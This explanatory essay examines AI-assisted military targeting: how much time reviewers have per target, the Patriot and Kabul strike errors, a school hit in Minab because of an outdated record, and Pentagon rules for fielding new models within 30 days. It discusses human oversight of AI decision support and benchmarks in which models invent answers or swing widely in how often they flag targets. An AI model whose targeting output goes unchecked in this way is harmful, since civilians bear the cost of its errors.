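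On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system displayed a false ballistic missile track. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had put launchers on standby after the first accident. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so they could fire as soon as they were ready.

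The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriots' operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would be right about 99.995 percent of the aircraft. It would still raise about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a fifth of the alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew that had practised mainly against real attacks would have had little preparation for false alarms.

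### Minutes per target

A Patriot crew must decide quickly because a missile may be on its way. Most of the fixed targets in Iran were not about to move, so the time for checking depended on the pace commanders set and the number of reviewers. At 1,000 targets a day, a single desk working around the clock has 86 seconds for each (1,440 minutes divided by 1,000). The table gives the minutes available per target with more desks, at the campaign's first-day rate, at its average rate and at 5,000 a day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from a book on Project Maven.

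| Pace | 1 desk | 10 desks | 50 desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (13,000 strikes over 38 days) | 4.2 | 42 | 210 |
| 1,000 a day | 1.4 | 14 | 72 |
| 5,000 a day | 0.3 | 2.9 | 14 |

These figures are based on the assumption that each target goes through one desk on the day of its strike. In practice, several specialists handle each target, and many of the targets in Iran were on file beforehand. The published totals don't include the number of reviewers, so they don't show that people had only a minute and a half for each target.

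A faster pace can also cause more harm even if the quality of checking stays the same. If 1 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the wrong ones, one gets through. With 13,000 targets at the same rates, 13 get through.

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at different information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the Minab site unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones. A second and third reviewer reading the same database would probably have agreed with the first, just as copies of one program make the same mistakes. The school also had its own website, so a brief search outside the database might have helped more than another hour of studying it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting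 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

### A strike that people got wrong

People can also misidentify a target when they have hours to analyse it. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. Commanders had intelligence that militants would use such a car in another attack. They judged the driver's stops suspicious, mistook the containers he loaded for explosives, and ordered a missile strike. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them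 children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Once the analysts believed they had found the right Corolla, they fitted each new observation to that belief. Said's review also found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the strike, though the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended having a separate group in the room to challenge the analysts' conclusions.

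Software could do part of that job. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, suggested using AI to detect civilians entering a target area, find signs that a building is protected, and alert staff when a place has changed since the last assessment. An alert about the child in Kabul would have had two minutes to reach someone able to stop the missile. In Minab, software that compared pictures from different years would have had almost a decade to detect the playground.

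A false alarm also does less harm in this use. Staff lose time rechecking a barracks that software wrongly flags as a possible school, but children may die if software mistakes a school for a barracks and proposes it as a target. Engineers can therefore set the threshold for alerts low, as long as staff don't receive so many false alarms that they stop reading them. The reports about Minab suggest that this condition is hard to meet, since some alerts existed and staff reportedly bypassed them in a hurry.

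### Orientation and institutions

The Kabul analysts had plenty of time and information but misunderstood what they saw. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd put understanding at the centre of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), his account of combat decisions. To orient is to make sense of observations using experience, culture and earlier knowledge. People often cite Boyd in favour of speed, because the side that completes its loops faster can leave the other reacting to a situation that no longer exists, though a faster loop only produces mistakes sooner if orientation is wrong. James Johnson, a scholar of military technology, argues in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* that reading Boyd this way neglects orientation. He argues that AI can speed up observation and some actions but is poorly suited to interpreting ambiguous situations, in which commanders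 have to weigh purposes, values and an opponent's intentions.

Johnson's argument that speed is not an advantage in itself is strong. His claim about what machines can never do is less convincing, since recent language models form hypotheses about unfamiliar games and correct many of their own wrong beliefs. Experienced people can also misread a situation, as they did in Kabul. In principle, software that finds targets faster leaves people more time to interpret them, but commanders decide whether to use that time to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets.

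Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, studies organisations more than minds. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), written with Avi Goldfarb, treats AI as a way to make predictions with little effort, which raises the value of good data and of judgement about what matters. His *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI succeeds where stable institutions produce plentiful, consistent data and people broadly agree on the goals. Banks and shops have laws, standards and shared records, but war disrupts such arrangements and opponents attack them. Lindsay expects armed forces to have more success with AI in orderly work such as logistics and administration.

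Minab fits his account well. The relevant information existed, but two systems were not connected and nobody was responsible for making sure the correction got through. A better language model would not have changed either fact. The case fits his contrast between war and peace less well, because the record went out of date through a failure of ordinary administration in the years before this war began.

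A proposal from the US Army War College would have evaluators assess the whole human-machine system instead of testing the software and training its users separately. One way to do this would be to add 50 records known to be outdated to a realistic list of targets, run an exercise at wartime pace and count how many of those records the team stops. Evaluators could then repeat the exercise with a team that doesn't use the software. If the assisted team stops 30 and the other stops 45, the software has made the process worse, even if its detections are excellent. Small exercises can reveal differences this large, but they can't show that failures are rare.

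### New models within 30 days

Pentagon policy since January 2026 makes it harder to keep such assessments up to date. In his AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for arrangements with vendors that let the military deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He called this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Some accounts, such as GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, say that the latest models must reach military users within that time. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) instead summarises the memo as concerning the ability to deliver and integrate models that fast. In June, however, a presidential memorandum mandated deployment within a month,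 according to Kane and Chaudhry.

The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not set by law, including those for testing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports Hegseth as saying that barriers in areas such as data sharing, testing and contracting now count as operational risks.

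Officials argue that models improve so quickly that the military "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. GovCIO adds that the memo is partly a response to China's military build-up. Slow adoption does leave staff working with last year's model, including mistakes that a newer one may not make.

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this and call the removal of many old barriers long overdue. They object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models at the same rate. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, it raised the number of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The presidential memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI but doesn't assign the work to any office or direct funding to it. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that haste can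 be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and avoid a model whose failures nobody has mapped. They support their concern about reliability with a 2025 benchmark in which models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures are too old to describe the models the Pentagon would adopt now.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that AI developers set most of their own standards, and that the safety tests they use to approve a model for sale don't cover international law or military decision support.

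Successive versions of a model can also behave very differently. In the Vals tests on satellite pictures, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of responses, and Opus 5.5, released ten months later, did so in 92 percent. xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent over the same period, as NDTV reports. After a change like the one in Opus, a reviewer used to seeing few marked targets would have far more to check.

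Some testing fits easily into 30 days. Evaluators could test each new model within hours on a standing collection of outdated records, altered pictures and protected buildings, and compare its mistakes with the previous model's. Testing how reviewers work with the new model takes longer, because they have to use it for a while before they learn when to doubt it. With eight suppliers releasing new versions every few months, reviewers may have to start again before they have finished learning.
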